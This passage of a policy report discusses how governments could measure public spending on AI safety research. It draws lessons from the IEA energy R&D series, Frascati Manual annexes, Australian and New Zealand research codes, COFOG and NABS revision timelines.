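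One of the 292 is "nuclear plant safety and integrity". The NABS list has no separate line for research on reactor safety, which would normally be counted under energy. The IEA series shows that governments can agree to count safety research on one technology separately, at least where they already have staff collecting the other data on that technology.

The second D in the title stands for demonstration, which means building and running a prototype at or near commercial scale to see how it performs. Much of this isn't research under the OECD's definition. The IEA includes demonstration because governments often take risks at this stage that private investors won't, but asks countries to report it separately from R&D so that readers can leave it out.

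An AI safety series could treat routine model testing in the same way. The institute in the example would report 20 million for research and 10 million for tests. The first figure would be comparable with GBARD, and adding the second would give the government's total spending on AI safety.

Large demonstration projects can also distort the totals. Enlit World attributes a peak in the energy series mainly to $9 billion of EU awards in 2023, which the IEA assigned to that year only after the final commitments were signed. A single large testing centre could cause a similar peak in a much smaller AI safety series.

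#### Who does the work

Energy ministries and agencies compile much of the data, and their knowledge of the subject helps. Canada's natural resources department surveys about 30 federal bodies and every province and territory. In Austria, an energy agency compiles the data for the ministry by combining funding agencies' records with a voluntary survey, in which universities and institutes report the energy research they fund themselves. The agency estimates that the survey covers over 80% of the higher education total.

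The Austrian method could capture research missing from almost every other source. If compilers of AI safety figures asked universities the same question, they would find the 5 million that staff spend from the block grant, and the series in the example would rise from 50 to 55 million. Australia's energy figures leave out the government's direct funding of universities because the data are too limited, and an AI safety series that did the same would stay at 50 million.

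Such differences occur throughout the energy series. Austria reports money committed, Brazil reports money paid out, and Belgium's federal figures are final budget amounts. Some Flemish institutions changed their reporting schemes, which caused a difference between their 2024 and 2025 figures. A country that can't place a sum under a particular technology can enter it as "unallocated". The data are therefore less uniform than the long list of technologies suggests, but still far more informative about energy than a single chapter total.

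The list also needs updating. The IEA revised it in 2025 for the first time since 2011, adding critical minerals and moving hydrogen for road vehicles from the hydrogen group to transport. It then held a webinar to show compilers how to use the new codes. Fourteen years between revisions would be much too long for AI, because a list of safety topics from 2011 would have had no place for language models that act as agents.

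| | IEA energy series | What an AI safety version would need |
|---|---|---|
| Host | IEA, with a secretariat and member governments | A body that governments trust and agree to report to |
| National compilers | Often energy ministries or agencies | One office per country with access to other ministries' records |
| Subject list | Nine groups, 292 technologies | A short list, with a rule for projects that are only partly about safety |
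| Work beyond research | Demonstration, reported separately | Routine testing, reported separately |
| Companies' own spending | Figures from four countries | Probably left out at first |
| Updates | May and October each year | Yearly figures, with frequent changes to the list |

The energy series also comes out sooner than the OECD's full analysis of GBARD. Its May 2026 edition already included provisional figures for 2025 and 2026, although several countries' data stopped at 2024.

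It is less clear that governments would pay for an AI safety version, because it would cover much less spending. GreenTech Lead's *IEA highlights steady growth in global public investment in clean energy innovation* puts the energy total for 2024 at $26.8 billion, about 280 times the $96 million a year for the known AI safety programmes in the United States, Britain and Canada. Austria alone recorded €333.8 million of public energy research and demonstration in 2025, which *Energy R&D 2025* (Indinger, Bettin and Rollings, 2026) describes in 95 pages. However, AI safety has few large funders, and a handful of people could probably contact most of them.

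Defence would remain the largest gap. If the defence ministry in the example declined to report its drone project, the series would show 38 million, and readers might not know that anything was missing.

A less ambitious option would be an annex on AI safety in the *Frascati Manual*. The 2002 edition had an annex on research related to health, information technology and biotechnology, three subjects that the standard classifications could not show. The OECD's *Annexes to the Frascati Manual* says that such figures often require combining several classifications or writing new survey questions. An AI safety annex could at least give countries a common definition, even if nobody maintained a permanent data series.

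### Finer national codes

Australia and New Zealand classify research much more finely than the OECD. Their joint classification, revised in 2020, has one list for fields and another for objectives. The fields include groups for artificial intelligence and machine learning, and a narrower code for the fairness, accountability, transparency, trust and ethics of computer systems. The list of objectives also has a code for artificial intelligence, so these two countries have not treated the objection about means and purposes as decisive.

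The code for trust and ethics is the closest to AI safety, but the two only partly overlap. The code would also cover a study of whether a benefits office can explain its software's decisions, even if the software contains no AI. A project on models that deceive their testers could go there or under machine learning, and the proof that a neural network's output stays within set limits would more naturally go under machine learning. Counting only the trust and ethics code would therefore miss safety projects, while counting all the AI codes would again include the work on faster training.

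The energy series shows that such codes can be useful in practice. Australia's compilers use objective codes to identify energy research among Australian Research Council grants, so they don't need a keyword search or a program that reads descriptions. But the finest levels of detail are not available for all projects, and the approach works only for funders that use the codes.

If only the research council in the example had a code for AI safety, the figure would be 10 million. If the institute and both ministries used the code too, the figure would be 50 million, the same as in a separate series. Either way, the code would disappear when the country converted its figures into the fourteen chapters, so foreign readers would have to go to the national data.

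A country could adopt a code for AI safety research without waiting for others, so this is the easiest of the four changes to start. Comparisons with other countries would be poor until they used the same definition.

### Why COFOG is no substitute

The Classification of the Functions of Government (COFOG) sorts all public spending by purpose. Its main headings are much like the NABS chapters, so an AI safety institute would be as hard to place in COFOG as it is in NABS.

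The OECD gives three reasons for not using COFOG for research budgets. COFOG's categories weren't designed to describe research, they don't match the OECD's definition of R&D, and few countries had implemented it when the OECD revised its manual in 2015. COFOG covers all kinds of spending, so it would also include the institute's routine tests. But its tables show spending by function rather than by institution, so they wouldn't show the institute's full cost of 30 million.

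### Is anyone revising the lists?

In February 2025 the OECD's expert group on science and technology indicators wrote that it did not envisage a wholesale revision of the *Frascati Manual* "for the time being" and would write supplements to the 2015 edition instead. As of late 2026, the OECD still presents that edition as current, with supplements on software and on business surveys.

The group's agenda includes AI, but mostly the question of what counts as research. The OECD has published its final software guidance, which includes advice on machine learning projects. This might help a compiler decide whether an institute's work on a new test is research or routine programming. The 2025 draft explicitly does not aim to propose ways of measuring AI's role in research. It mentions separate work on detailed tagging of projects in funding databases, which is closer to what AI safety needs than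 a new chapter would be.

The draft leaves some broader questions about software to a future edition of the manual or to the Blue Sky Forum, a conference on science statistics that the OECD holds every ten years. The OECD (2026) scheduled the latest one for September 2026 in Paris. The goals it set beforehand included reassessing how to measure science and supporting new measurement standards, but did not mention AI safety or a change to the list of objectives.

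Eurostat is responsible for NABS itself, and its intentions are less clear. The OECD describes its own version of the list as open to revision. Countries took about three years to agree on the last revision. If Eurostat began another in January 2027 and it took as long, countries might agree on an AI line around the start of 2030 and apply it to their 2031 budgets. Under current EU deadlines, the final figures for 2031 would be due at the end of 2032.
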